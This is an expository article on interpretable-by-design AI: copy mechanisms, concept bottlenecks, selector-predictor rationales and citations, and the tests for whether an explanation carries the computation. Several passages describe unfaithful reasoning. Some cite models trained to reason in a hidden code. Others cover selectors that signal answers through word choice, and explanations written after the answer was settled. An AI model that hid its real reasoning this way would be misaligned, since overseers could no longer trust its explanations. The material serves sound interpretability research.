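# Routing a Model's Computation Through Its Explanation: Copy Mechanisms, Concept Bottlenecks and Enforced Citations

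## What must hold for an explanation to carry the computation

Some AI systems put a readable object, called the intermediate, between the input and the answer. A medical classifier may first score a list of named findings and then compute a diagnosis from those scores. A search assistant may retrieve documents and quote one of them to support its reply. Other designs copy words from the input, select a passage, or write a short program for another machine to run. Engineers choose these designs because most explanations of neural networks are produced after the answer and need not reflect the calculation behind it. They hope that if the answer has to pass through the intermediate, the intermediate will affect the answer.

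Suppose someone describes a mushroom (white gills, a ring on the stem, a cup at the base, found under an oak) and asks three systems whether it is safe to eat. All three answer no. The first is an ordinary classifier with a text generator attached. After the classifier answers, the generator writes that white gills and a cup at the base are marks of the death cap. The second fills in a form with yes-or-no entries for gills, ring and cup, and computes its answer from the form alone. The third retrieves pages from a field guide, answers, and cites a page that lists mushrooms with these features as deadly.

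The generated text proves nothing about the classifier. The generator learned to write what people write in such cases, and it could have produced the same sentence if the classifier had reacted only to the word "oak". The form proves more. If the final calculation has no other input, the answer depends only on the entries, although how the system arrived at them remains unknown. The citation lets a reader check that a source supports the answer, but it does not show that the system used the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that knows the answer from its training and then finds a page that agrees (post-rationalization) can produce exactly the same output as a model that took the answer from the page.

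### Plausible, faithful and load-bearing explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge takes it for the model's real reasoning.

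Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings as a measure of faithfulness, since anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need one. They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. They argue that a developer's claim that a model is interpretable by design needs the same tests as any after-the-fact explanation. They also expect every explanation to lose some detail of the process it describes, so they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary with the model, the task and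 the input.

An explanation is load-bearing if the answer depends on it, so that changing the explanation changes the answer to the one the new explanation implies. For example, if someone changes the form's entry for the cup from yes to no and the answer changes to match, the form is load-bearing. If the answer turns into nonsense, the edit may just have broken something. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, therefore wrote lookup puzzles out of invented words, in which each altered step implies one particular new answer. When they edited a step in the written reasoning of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced only the model's internal activations at that step, it did so in 76.9%. They conclude that scores from text editing should be read as upper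 bounds. They tested two small models on one artificial task, so the size of the gap may well differ for other models and tasks.

How much a model relies on its written reasoning also depends on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step of a model's reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. When the error was numerical, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 reached a wrong answer in about 4% of continuations on grade-school mathematics problems, where it made little use of its written steps because it could do without them. On harder multistep arithmetic, it reached a wrong answer in 64.5% of continuations.

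An explanation can be unfaithful even when the model fully depends on it. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained models to write their reasoning in a fixed code that replaces numerals and task vocabulary with other symbols. Deleting this reasoning hurts performance, but someone who reads the words in their ordinary sense will misunderstand what the model is doing. To detect this, they propose paraphrasing the text. If rewording it while keeping its meaning makes the answer much less likely, the model was relying on something other than the meaning.

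### The chain from input to answer

Let X be the input, Z the intermediate and Y the system's answer. In the strict version of the design, X → Z → Y, one component computes Z from X, and another computes Y from Z without access to X.

Information theory lets us state exactly what this arrangement guarantees. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and a choice among eight takes three bits. The mutual information of two quantities X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when they are independent. The conditional version, I(X; Y | Z), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known.

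In a strict chain, I(X; Y | Z) = 0. Once the completed mushroom form is known, the original description does not help predict the system's answer. It also follows that I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z), because later processing cannot restore information about the input that Z has lost. A form with three yes-or-no entries passes on at most three bits, so the final component can distinguish only eight cases, even if the input is a photograph with millions of pixels.

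This guarantee comes from the architecture, so it holds for every input, however much the model is trained. For robotics and driving, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) similarly describes a faithful system as a chain from observation through successive reasoning steps to action, so that the action arises "through the trace rather than alongside it". The paper reserves the term mechanistic faithfulness for systems in which the steps mediate the computation of the action, and only interventions on the steps can establish that they do.

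However, the guarantee only limits what can reach the answer. It doesn't require the answer to depend on the form, so a system that replies "not safe" to every form satisfies the equation. The equation also doesn't restrict what Z contains, so a system that copies the whole input into Z is still a strict chain.

This can happen less visibly with concept scores. Imagine that the mushroom system passes on a score between 0.00 and 1.00 for "white gills", and that people read anything above 0.50 as yes. Fifty different scores now read as yes, and the choice among them can carry up to log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information that is not in the label. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that standard training pushes each score to predict its concept but does not stop it from encoding other things, in the worst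 case the entire input. Preventing this requires a separate condition, I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0, where Cⱼ is the true value of a concept and Zⱼ is its score. Once someone knows whether the gills are white, the score should reveal nothing more about the mushroom. Removing the direct connection from X to Y does not ensure that this condition holds.

Training can even work against it, because the input often contains evidence about the correct answer that the named concepts leave out. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives the example of an image that changes so that "red" and "edible" remain true but the object is no longer an apple. A model that uses only those two concepts cannot tell apples from other red, edible things. If training rewards the model for telling them apart, the missing information can easily end up in spare capacity in the scores.

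### Three ways the explanation can fail

A side channel is a path by which information reaches the answer without passing through the intermediate. Most language models that write out a checklist and then answer have one, because they can still read the original question while answering. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) looked for its effects in tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate. In one task, a model traces a short Python function line by line and then states the output. The largest model they tested, Qwen3-235B, gave an output consistent with its own trace 74% of the time, but it was consistent both before and after the researchers altered a value in the trace only 16% of the time. The model could still read the function and work out the output from it. Somov and colleagues attribute some of the failures across their tasks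 to trouble with the final calculation, but lack of skill is a poor explanation here because the largest model also had the widest gap between these two rates.

A side channel may matter much more for one task than for another. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, replaced GPT-4's written reasoning with random content. Its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.8% to 99.4%, so the model evidently had another route to the answer, but its accuracy at multiplication fell from 81.6% to 4.0%.

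Leakage is information that the intermediate carries beyond its human-readable meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe it for systems in which a selector marks some words of a text and a predictor sees only those words. The selector could mark commas in texts of one class and periods in texts of the other, so that the predictor would need only the punctuation. The prediction would still depend only on the marked text, but a person who assumes that the marked words matter for their meaning would misunderstand how the system works. Extra information carried in the spare decimals of a concept score is also leakage, which researchers call concept leakage.

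The remaining failure occurs when an opaque process determines the answer before it selects the intermediate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review whose writer found a movie about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. The selector has learned a correlation between "Iran" and negative reviews, but it has also learned to imitate the highlights people choose, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. So it passes on "disappointed", and the predictor answers "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the answer positive. The selector isn't using "disappointed" as a code, since the word has its usual meaning, and no information bypasses the marked word. The explanation still misleads because it omits "Iran", the word that determined the answer.

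Measurements on reasoning models support the conclusion of that thought experiment. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B partway through their reasoning. On multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probes could often identify the answer near the start, well before another model reading the text could. The probes' lead was much smaller on graduate-level science questions.

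A probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not be using it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could read a model's decision about whether to call an external tool from its activations, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. They also pushed the activations toward the opposite decision, which changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

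### Causal and semantic faithfulness

A strict chain closes the side channel but leaves the other two problems unsolved. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, divides faithfulness more finely, into a causal part and a semantic part, which helps to show what a given test can detect.

Causal faithfulness means that a variable has the effect the explanation states. The variable must take part in computing the output, and the explanation must predict, within a set tolerance, how much the output will change when someone changes the variable. For example, if an explanation credits the concept "sports" with 2 points of a word's score, removing the concept should lower that score by about 2 points. Training must also have prepared the model for that kind of change, since otherwise the result shows only how the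 model behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

Semantic faithfulness requires that the human-readable description of each variable be accurate and that the described variables together account for at least a stated share of the output. Madsen and colleagues require the explanation to report the rest as a residual. For example, if the output is a score of 5 and named concepts supply 4, the concepts cover 80% and the residual is 1.

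An explanation can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labeled "sports" that also encodes hidden information about gender. Removing the variable changes the output by exactly the predicted amount, so the explanation is causally faithful, but it is not semantically faithful because the label is incomplete. Suppose an auditor turns "sports" down in a system that ranks job applicants and sees the ranking change. The auditor will attribute the change to sport, although gender may have caused it. Repeating the intervention will not expose the mistake, because the output will match the prediction every time. To find it, the auditor must test what else can be recovered from the variable.

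In these terms, a side channel can appear as low coverage, and leakage as an inaccurate description. An answer settled in advance can still satisfy every condition. For example, the predictor uses the word "disappointed" in its calculation, the word has the effect that the explanation states and means what it appears to mean, and the predictor saw nothing else. To learn why the selector chose "disappointed", a reader has to go back to the input and change "Iran". Madsen and colleagues limit their guarantee to specified questions about a model and do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

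## Copying output words from the input

A word copied from the input is about the smallest intermediate a system can have. When a news summariser prints a name by pointing to its place in the article, a reader can look there and find the name. Engineers developed copying mainly to let networks print names missing from their fixed vocabularies. But a pointer also records where a word came from, so it is a possible explanation of the output.

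### Pointing to a position

*Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) addresses problems in which the possible outputs change with the input. One is finding the convex hull of a set of points on a plane, which means listing the points that a rubber band stretched around the whole set would touch. The number of candidates at each step equals the number of points in the input, so a network with a fixed list of outputs fits only one input size.

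Their network has two parts. An encoder reads the input one element at a time and produces a vector eⱼ, the encoder state, for each position j. A decoder then produces the output step by step and keeps a state d of its own. At each step, the network gives every input position a score:

uⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W₁eⱼ + W₂d)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector v are learned in training. The matrices combine the encoder state with the decoder state, tanh maps each component of the result into the range from −1 to 1, and v provides the weights for summing the components into a single score. Softmax then turns the scores into the probabilities of outputting each position by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The element at the chosen position becomes the decoder's next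 input.

The scoring formula comes from attention, a mechanism that lets a decoder use information from the whole input. Ordinary attention averages the encoder states, weighted by the probabilities, and later layers compute the output from that average. A pointer network skips the averaging and outputs the probabilities over input positions directly.

This difference bears on the dispute over whether attention weights explain what a model does. The weights are part of the calculation, since they determine how much each encoder state contributes to the average. But later layers can process that average in any way, and if two encoder states are nearly alike, moving weight from one word to the other changes the apparent explanation while hardly changing the output. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) adds that training compares a pointer with a correct target, whereas attention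 weights are usually neither correct nor incorrect, because they only serve a later prediction. In a pointer network, the chosen position certainly produced the output, but one can still ask why the network chose it.

On sets of 50 points, Vinyals and colleagues' network found exactly the right convex hull in 72.6% of cases, compared with 38.9% for a network with ordinary attention and 1.9% for one without attention. After training on sets of 5 to 50 points, it could also run on sets of 500, where it was exactly right only 1.3% of the time, although its hulls covered 99.2% of the true area. Even its wrong answers contained no invented points, because the network could only output points from the input.

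### Mixing copying with ordinary generation

A summary or reply usually needs some words that are not in the input. Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016) therefore built CopyNet, which can either copy a word from the input or generate one at each step, in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*. In one of their examples, someone says their name is Chandralekha, and a good reply repeats the name.

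CopyNet scores each word in its vocabulary and each position in the input, then puts all the scores into a single softmax. Copying and generating therefore compete for probability, and a word that can be produced both ways gets the sum of the probabilities. After copying a word, the decoder also receives the encoder state from that word's position. The location information in this state helps the network move on to the next word and copy a whole phrase. On artificial tasks that required the output to contain a random string twice, CopyNet got the entire output right 98.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a network with attention but no copying.

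See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, used an explicit gate instead. Their pointer-generator, which summarises news articles, computes a number p_gen between 0 and 1 at each step from the decoder's state, its latest input word and the attention-weighted average of the article. The probability that the next word is w is then

P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · A(w)

where P_vocab(w) is the probability of w under the vocabulary distribution and A(w) is the total attention on all the places where w stands in the article. Suppose p_gen is 0.3, the vocabulary distribution gives the word 0.02, and its positions in the article receive a total attention of 0.6. Generation contributes 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 and copying contributes 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the word's probability is 0.426, almost all of it from copying.

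A purely copied word has a known source position because the system chose a place in the input and printed the word there. A pointer network guarantees this for every output. The pointer-generator gives a weaker guarantee because, before it picks a word, it adds the probability of generating that word from its vocabulary to the probabilities of copying it from each place it occurs in the article. For a common word such as "the", a reader gets only a set of weights over possible origins. A word missing from the vocabulary must have come from the article, though possibly from any of several places.

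An output word can appear in the source without the system having copied it. Godey and Artzi (2026) report in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text, also appear earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch. Much of any output will therefore match its source by coincidence.

### How much the pointer-generator copies

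The pointer-generator's average probability of generating a word rather than copying one, p_gen, rose from about 0.30 at the start of training to about 0.53 by the end. In tests on new articles it averaged 0.17, so the model copied far more. See and colleagues think this is because the decoder receives the previous word of a human-written summary at each training step, but receives its own previous word in tests. The finished model copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human summaries.

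Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, examined the gate's values for individual words in the same model and measured a mean p_gen of 0.204. Of the tokens with p_gen above 0.95, 92.1% were punctuation marks at the end of a sentence. The model mostly used generation to cut copied sentences short.

Even when p_gen was high, the wording often matched the article. Of the five-token sequences ending in such a punctuation mark, 52% also appeared in the article. The vocabulary distribution often supplied the same token that came next in the article, so p_gen is a poor guide to which words match the source.

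Wilber and colleagues also intervened on the gate by setting a minimum for p_gen. One article reported that the footballer Raheem Sterling, aged 20, had scored six goals that season. With a minimum of 0.75, the summary gave the right figure in one sentence and "just three goals" in the next. With a minimum of 1, which turns copying off, it described a 19-year-old and invented a match between Manchester United and Manchester City. The model still had access to the article through attention, but it needed copying to reproduce names and numbers accurately. Wilber and colleagues saw similar patterns in other sampled summaries but give no overall error rate.

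The same architecture had a mean p_gen of 0.828 when trained on XSum, a collection of one-sentence news summaries that are hard to assemble from the article's own words. This model copied little except names and parts of quotations. In one summary, it wrote that firefighters were still searching for a man, although the article described the rescue in the past tense. The architecture allows copying but doesn't require a minimum amount, so how much of the output is copied depends largely on the training data.

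### What a source position leaves out

The vocabulary route is a side channel. Attention passes an average of the encoder states to the vocabulary distribution, so information from the article can reach the output without the system copying any words. Removing this route would leave a strict chain in which each output word depends on a chosen position, but the choice of position would be no easier to understand.

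One obstacle is that an encoder state describes more than the word at its position. Gu and colleagues note that when an encoder reads the text in both directions, each state contains information from both ends. In the mushroom example, a system might point to "white gills" because the word "oak", elsewhere in the description, has changed the encoder state at "gills". A reader would see only that the system pointed to the gills. Encoding each word in isolation would prevent this, but the network could no longer tell two occurrences of a word apart, and CopyNet would lose the location information that helps it copy phrases. Systems that select evidence first and discard the rest have the same problem at the selection step, as with "Iran" in the film review.

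A sentence can be false even if the reader knows where every word came from. In one of See and colleagues' own examples, an article reported that Nigeria's new president, Muhammadu Buhari, planned to fight the country's long-standing corruption and to curb violence in its northeast. A version of the pointer-generator wrote that he would "fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria", joining two phrases from the article into a plan that the article never mentions. See and colleagues nevertheless describe this summary as accurate but repetitive, which suggests that such errors are easy to miss.

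Cutting a sentence short can have the same effect. Another article called a rugby player's signing a coup for the club Munster and said that head coach Anthony Foley believed the player would be a great addition. The summary stopped after Foley's name, so it described the signing as a coup for Munster and Foley. A program that checked only whether each word came from the article would accept both summaries. To catch these errors, it would have to check the whole claim against the article.

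### Copying phrases from a collection of texts

*Copy Is All You Need* (Lan, Cai et al., 2023) extended copying from words in a single input to phrases in a large collection of documents. The system represents each phrase by a vector built from the encoder states of its first and last words. To continue a text, it encodes the text so far as a vector and looks for phrases whose vectors match it closely. The same phrase in two documents has two different vectors and counts as two candidates. The system can also choose ordinary vocabulary tokens when no phrase fits, so it keeps the side channel.

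In the paper's illustration, the system continues a sentence about the release of the film *Dune*. It copies a phrase giving the cinema release date, October 22, 2021, and another about the film's reception. It then generates "Before that," from the vocabulary and copies a phrase about a festival premiere on September 3. Each date has a source, but the statement that the premiere came first depends on the two generated words. They are correct here, but the architecture would not have prevented the system from generating "After that" instead.

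Human graders preferred the system's continuations to those of an ordinary language model in 48% of comparisons and preferred the ordinary model's in 28%. They judged fluency and informativeness, so the result doesn't show whether the text was more accurate. When the system sampled phrases according to their probabilities, 43% of the copied phrases were single words. A reader learns little from the source of a single common word in a corpus of 100 million words.

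*Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (Min, Shi and colleagues, 2022) removed the vocabulary distribution altogether. Its model, NPM, fills a blank in a sentence using only phrases from a reference corpus. To fill in the location of the church Hagios Demetrios, it looks for phrases whose contexts resemble that of the blank and finds "Thessaloniki". It adds up the scores for every occurrence of the same phrase, so an answer always has at least one source and may have several.

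Because the corpus is separate from the model, Min and colleagues were able to replace the August 2019 version of Wikipedia with the August 2022 version without retraining. Accuracy rose from 2.9% to 17.5% on questions whose answers had changed between those dates, but only from 18.9% to 19.5% on questions whose answers had stayed the same. This is good evidence that the model's answers depend on the corpus, although most of them were still wrong.

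However, a model can depend on a source without copying from it. In the same test, T5, an ordinary text generator, improved from 3.0% to 20.1% on the changed facts when its input included passages retrieved from Wikipedia. NPM's architecture adds the restriction that every answer must be a phrase from the corpus. The design also needs a lot of storage, since the vectors for all of English Wikipedia took 70 gigabytes of memory and 1.4 terabytes of disk space. So far, the model only fills in blanks and does not write continuous text.

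### Language models that copy from their context

Present-day language models do not always copy reliably, even though they can attend to every earlier word, so a separate pointer may still help. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, found that models often drift away from a passage partway through or fail to stop where it ends, even when the passage is in the input. Such errors matter for strings like the access keys in computer code, where one wrong character makes the key useless. Their add-on, CopyGen, decides whether to copy, predicts how much to copy, checks the result token by token and keeps only the longest valid stretch. Across three models and four tasks, it increased the rate of exact copies by 35% on average, which would mean, for example, a rise from 40% to 54%.

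*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to enforce exact copying. When the model begins a quoted span, the program allows only tokens that occur in the input. After that, it allows only the next token of the input or a closing quotation mark. The finished span must therefore be a verbatim piece of the input. Systems that answer with verified quotations need the same property. The constraint applies only inside the quotation marks, so the model can still misinterpret the quotation in the next sentence.

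Other methods encourage copying without enforcing it. *CoCoLex* (2025), a method for legal text, adds a copy distribution to the model's ordinary output and weights it by a measure of confidence. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, trained models to prefer answers that reuse the wording of the supplied documents. They measured copying by coverage and density. Copy coverage is the share of an answer's tokens that belong to fragments also found in the documents. Copy density is the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the length of the answer, so longer fragments raise it more. If a ten-word answer contains six copied words, each a separate fragment, both measures are 0.6. If the six words form one continuous fragment, coverage is still 0.6 but density is 3.6.

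Long and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on only 365 examples and tested it on FaithEval, a benchmark whose documents contradict what a model is likely to have learned. The model gave the answer in the document 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method and 69.2% for CoCoLex. Since memory alone would usually have led to a different answer, this is evidence that the documents influenced what the model wrote. The lead over the best competitor is harder to interpret, because 241 of the training examples came from FaithEval itself (though they were left out of the test) and the competitor did better on ConFiQA, the benchmark on which it had been trained. The method's structure also doesn't guarantee copying, since the model still generates every word from its ordinary vocabulary and a matching program identifies the copied fragments afterwards.

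Godey and Artzi returned to an explicit pointer and built it into language models from the start of training. Their copy head scores every earlier position as a source for the next token. The gate combines two probabilities. The ordinary output layer sets c, the probability of attempting a copy, and the copy head sets s, the probability of not copying because nothing in the context fits. The total weight on copying is c(1 − s), which is 0.6 when c is 0.8 and s is 0.25. They trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. One of these, in which each layer could attend directly to only the latest 256 tokens, found a seven-digit number hidden in a long text 99.4% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the same design without a copy head.

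But better scores do not prove that a model's answers come through the pointer. Godey and Artzi's models also became better at predicting tokens that they did not copy. When they stopped the training signal from flowing back through the copy head into the rest of the network, most of the benefit disappeared. They conclude that the copy head helps mainly by giving the network a better training signal. The network also kept some induction heads, which are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. In sequences of 128 tokens, the models with a copy head had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Some copying can therefore still pass through the ordinary output layer, where the pointer does not record it.

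Godey and Artzi tested how much the copy head could do alone by letting the model access documents only through it while answering. The model encoded each document independently. They used questions from HotpotQA, which each require two paragraphs to answer, and added irrelevant paragraphs. With five irrelevant paragraphs, the model kept 90% to 97% of the accuracy it had when it could read everything normally. With 500, it still answered 34% to 38% of the questions exactly right.

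This arrangement comes close to a strict chain from documents to copied words to answer, but it has two gaps. The documents affect whether the model copies or generates, so they can influence that choice even when it copies nothing. The model can also answer from what it learned in training. A model that never saw the documents got about 14% of the questions right.

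## Selecting the evidence first and predicting from it alone

A network that copies words can usually still read the rest of the input, so its output may depend on text that it didn't copy. Selector-predictor models remove that access by giving the predictor only the part of the input that the selector picks out, called the rationale. In the mushroom example, the selector might pass on "a cup at the base" and leave out the oak, and the predictor would have to judge the mushroom from that phrase alone.

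### Learning what to select

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained a selector and a predictor on beer reviews whose writers had rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. Nobody had marked the evidence for these ratings, so the selector had to use the ratings alone to learn which text to pick.

Let zₜ be 1 if the selector picks the t-th word of a review and 0 if it does not. If p(z, x) is the predictor's output for the selected words of review x, and y is the true rating, training minimises the average of

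cost = ‖p(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The λ₁ term penalises every selected word, and the λ₂ term penalises each start or stop in the selection, which favours whole phrases. Suppose λ₁ is 0.01 and λ₂ is 0.02. Four neighbouring words in the middle of a review then add 0.04 for length and 0.04 for one start and one stop, or 0.08 in total. Four scattered words add 0.04 for length and 0.16 for four starts and four stops, or 0.20 in total. Because each word is either selected or not, the sum of the three terms doesn't change smoothly with the selection. The system therefore samples selections at random and makes those with a lower sum more likely.

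For ratings of appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these came from sentences that people had marked as describing appearance. A model that chose words by attention weights reached 80.6%. The selector's rationales are plausible because it found the right sentences, but it may not have chosen the words for their meaning.

### Training the two parts separately

Training the selector and predictor together can be unreliable. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues repeated it from five random starting points, and the scores on one sentiment task ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. Their alternative, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), works in stages:

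1. An ordinary classifier learns the task from full texts.
2. A scoring method rates how important each word was to that classifier, for example by its attention weights.
3. A simple rule keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed length.
4. A new classifier learns the task from the extracted text alone.

The importance scores don't have to explain the original classifier faithfully, because they are only used to choose the text for the new one. Jain and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. The table gives the macro F1 score for the best variant of each approach. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms for each class, then averages over the classes, with 1 as a perfect score.

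| Task and dataset | Text kept | Full text | Trained together | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news articles (AGNews) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Findings of clinical trials (Evidence Inference) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (Movies) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Correctness of answers about a passage (MultiRC) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

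FRESH lost little accuracy on long film reviews and much more on single sentences, where 20% of the text is only three or four words. People shown only the continuous passages it selected from the film reviews classified 92% of the reviews correctly. But they also classified 84% correctly from randomly chosen passages, so being able to predict the answer from a rationale is weak evidence that the selector chose it well.

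The architecture guarantees that the predictor receives only the rationale, so no deleted word enters its calculation directly, however complicated the predictor is. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say why the selector chose a particular rationale. This matters because a deleted word can still determine the answer through the selector's choice, as "Iran" did in the film review.

### Signalling the answer through the choice of words

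A selector can choose 10 words from a text of 100 in about 17 trillion ways. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 44, so the choice can carry up to 44 bits beyond what the words mean, provided that the predictor can tell the selections apart. A positive-or-negative label takes only one bit. Even a selector that must pick 10 consecutive words has 91 passages to choose from, which allows about 6.5 bits.

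It is easy to build a selector that exploits this. Almost every English film review contains both "the" and "a", so the selector can read the whole review, classify it, and pass on "the" if the review is positive and "a" if it is negative. Given "The plot is a mess and the acting is worse", it passes on "a". The predictor only has to learn which word goes with which label, and the selector and predictor together will be as accurate as the selector's hidden classifier. Replacing "a" with "the" in the predictor's input changes the answer, so the rationale does control the answer, even though neither word is a reason to like or dislike a film.

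The penalties encourage this, because selecting one word incurs a smaller penalty than selecting "a mess" and "worse". *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. The proof assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more labels than input features, and that training penalises longer selections. Under these assumptions, the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor selects at most one feature per input. The selector classifies the input and passes the label to the predictor through the position of that feature.

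They also showed this happening with images of handwritten digits. L2X, which trains the selector and predictor together, passed on a single pixel out of 784, and its predictor still identified the right digit 96.0% of the time. To check whether the pixels themselves contained this information, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate classifier trained on images with randomly hidden pixels. It learns to predict the digit from any set of pixels, but it is not trained on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn a code from them. Given the pixels that L2X had selected, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

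In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) found signs of the same failure in text by examining the words a selector left out. Their selector predicts the label from the full beer review, then uses that prediction to choose about eight words. The predictor was 87.0% accurate from these words, almost the same as a classifier that read the whole review. But a separate classifier trained on the unselected words reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% when the selection was random, so the trained selector left out more evidence than a random one did. For a review that described a beer as cloudy, with lots of sediment, and compared it to swamp water, the selector picked ". looks", "no" and "no".

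Jacovi and Goldberg tried to recover each model's decision from the positions of the selected words alone. On IMDB film reviews, they succeeded 69.1% of the time for a jointly trained model and 54.2% for FRESH, compared with 50% for guessing. On news articles with four possible topics, the figures were 41.4% and 35.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. The positions therefore carry information about the decision even when the two parts are trained separately, though they point out that this doesn't prove the predictors use it. Positions can also reveal the label without the selector encoding it in them, for example if reviewers tend to put their complaints at the end.

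Some codes would be hard for a person to notice. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) first describes a selector that keeps one word of a positive review and two words of a negative one. In a less obvious version, a hidden classifier decides the label and the selector picks the three words that best fit that label. These rationales would look sensible to a reader, but they would explain the decision no better than the one-word and two-word code does.

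### A definition of signalled information

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a formal definition that covers both arbitrary codes and sensible-looking selections. Let v be a set of positions in the input, a the values found there, and Eᵥ a variable that equals 1 if the selector chose exactly those positions. A selection method is encoding if, for some selections that it actually makes,

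P(y | xᵥ = a, Eᵥ = 1) ≠ P(y | xᵥ = a)

The selector's choice of inputs gives information about the label y that the inputs themselves do not. In the toy example, the presence of "the" in a review hardly changes the odds that the review is positive, but if the selector picked "the", we know for certain whether it is.

A selection can be encoding even when it contains real evidence. Puli and colleagues give an example with three coin flips, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label matches a 90% of the time. If c is tails, it matches b 90% of the time. The selector shows a when c is heads and b when c is tails, but never c itself. Someone who knows only the value of a can guess the label correctly 70% of the time, because a matches the label 90% of the time when c is heads and half the time when c is tails. Someone who also knows that the selector showed a can infer that c was heads, which raises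 their accuracy to 90%.

Jethani and colleagues give a medical example with the same structure. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. When a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin level, heart imaging best predicts the risk of death, but a chest X-ray may be more useful when the level is normal. A selector that shows only the relevant image hides the blood test that determined which image was relevant, and a doctor might conclude that the test played no part. The film review with "Iran" and "disappointed" can also meet the definition. If the selector uses "Iran" to determine the answer and only then picks "disappointed", the selection gives more information about the answer than the word itself does.

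Large language models can also produce such explanations. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." In other reviews, the last sentence was an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the last sentence, which determined which adjective that was.

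### Tests and how selectors can pass them

EVAL-X detects arbitrary codes, since an independent classifier can infer almost nothing from the word "a". It is weaker against selections that look like evidence. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) took a film-review classifier's answer and selected the ten words in the review that were most typical of that answer in the training data. They used no information about how the classifier had reached its answer. EVAL-X still got 83.7% of the reviews right from these words, compared with the classifier's own 92.5%. Hsia and colleagues count only a drop of more than 10% as detection, so this selection went undetected. With 100 words, the two scores were practically equal.

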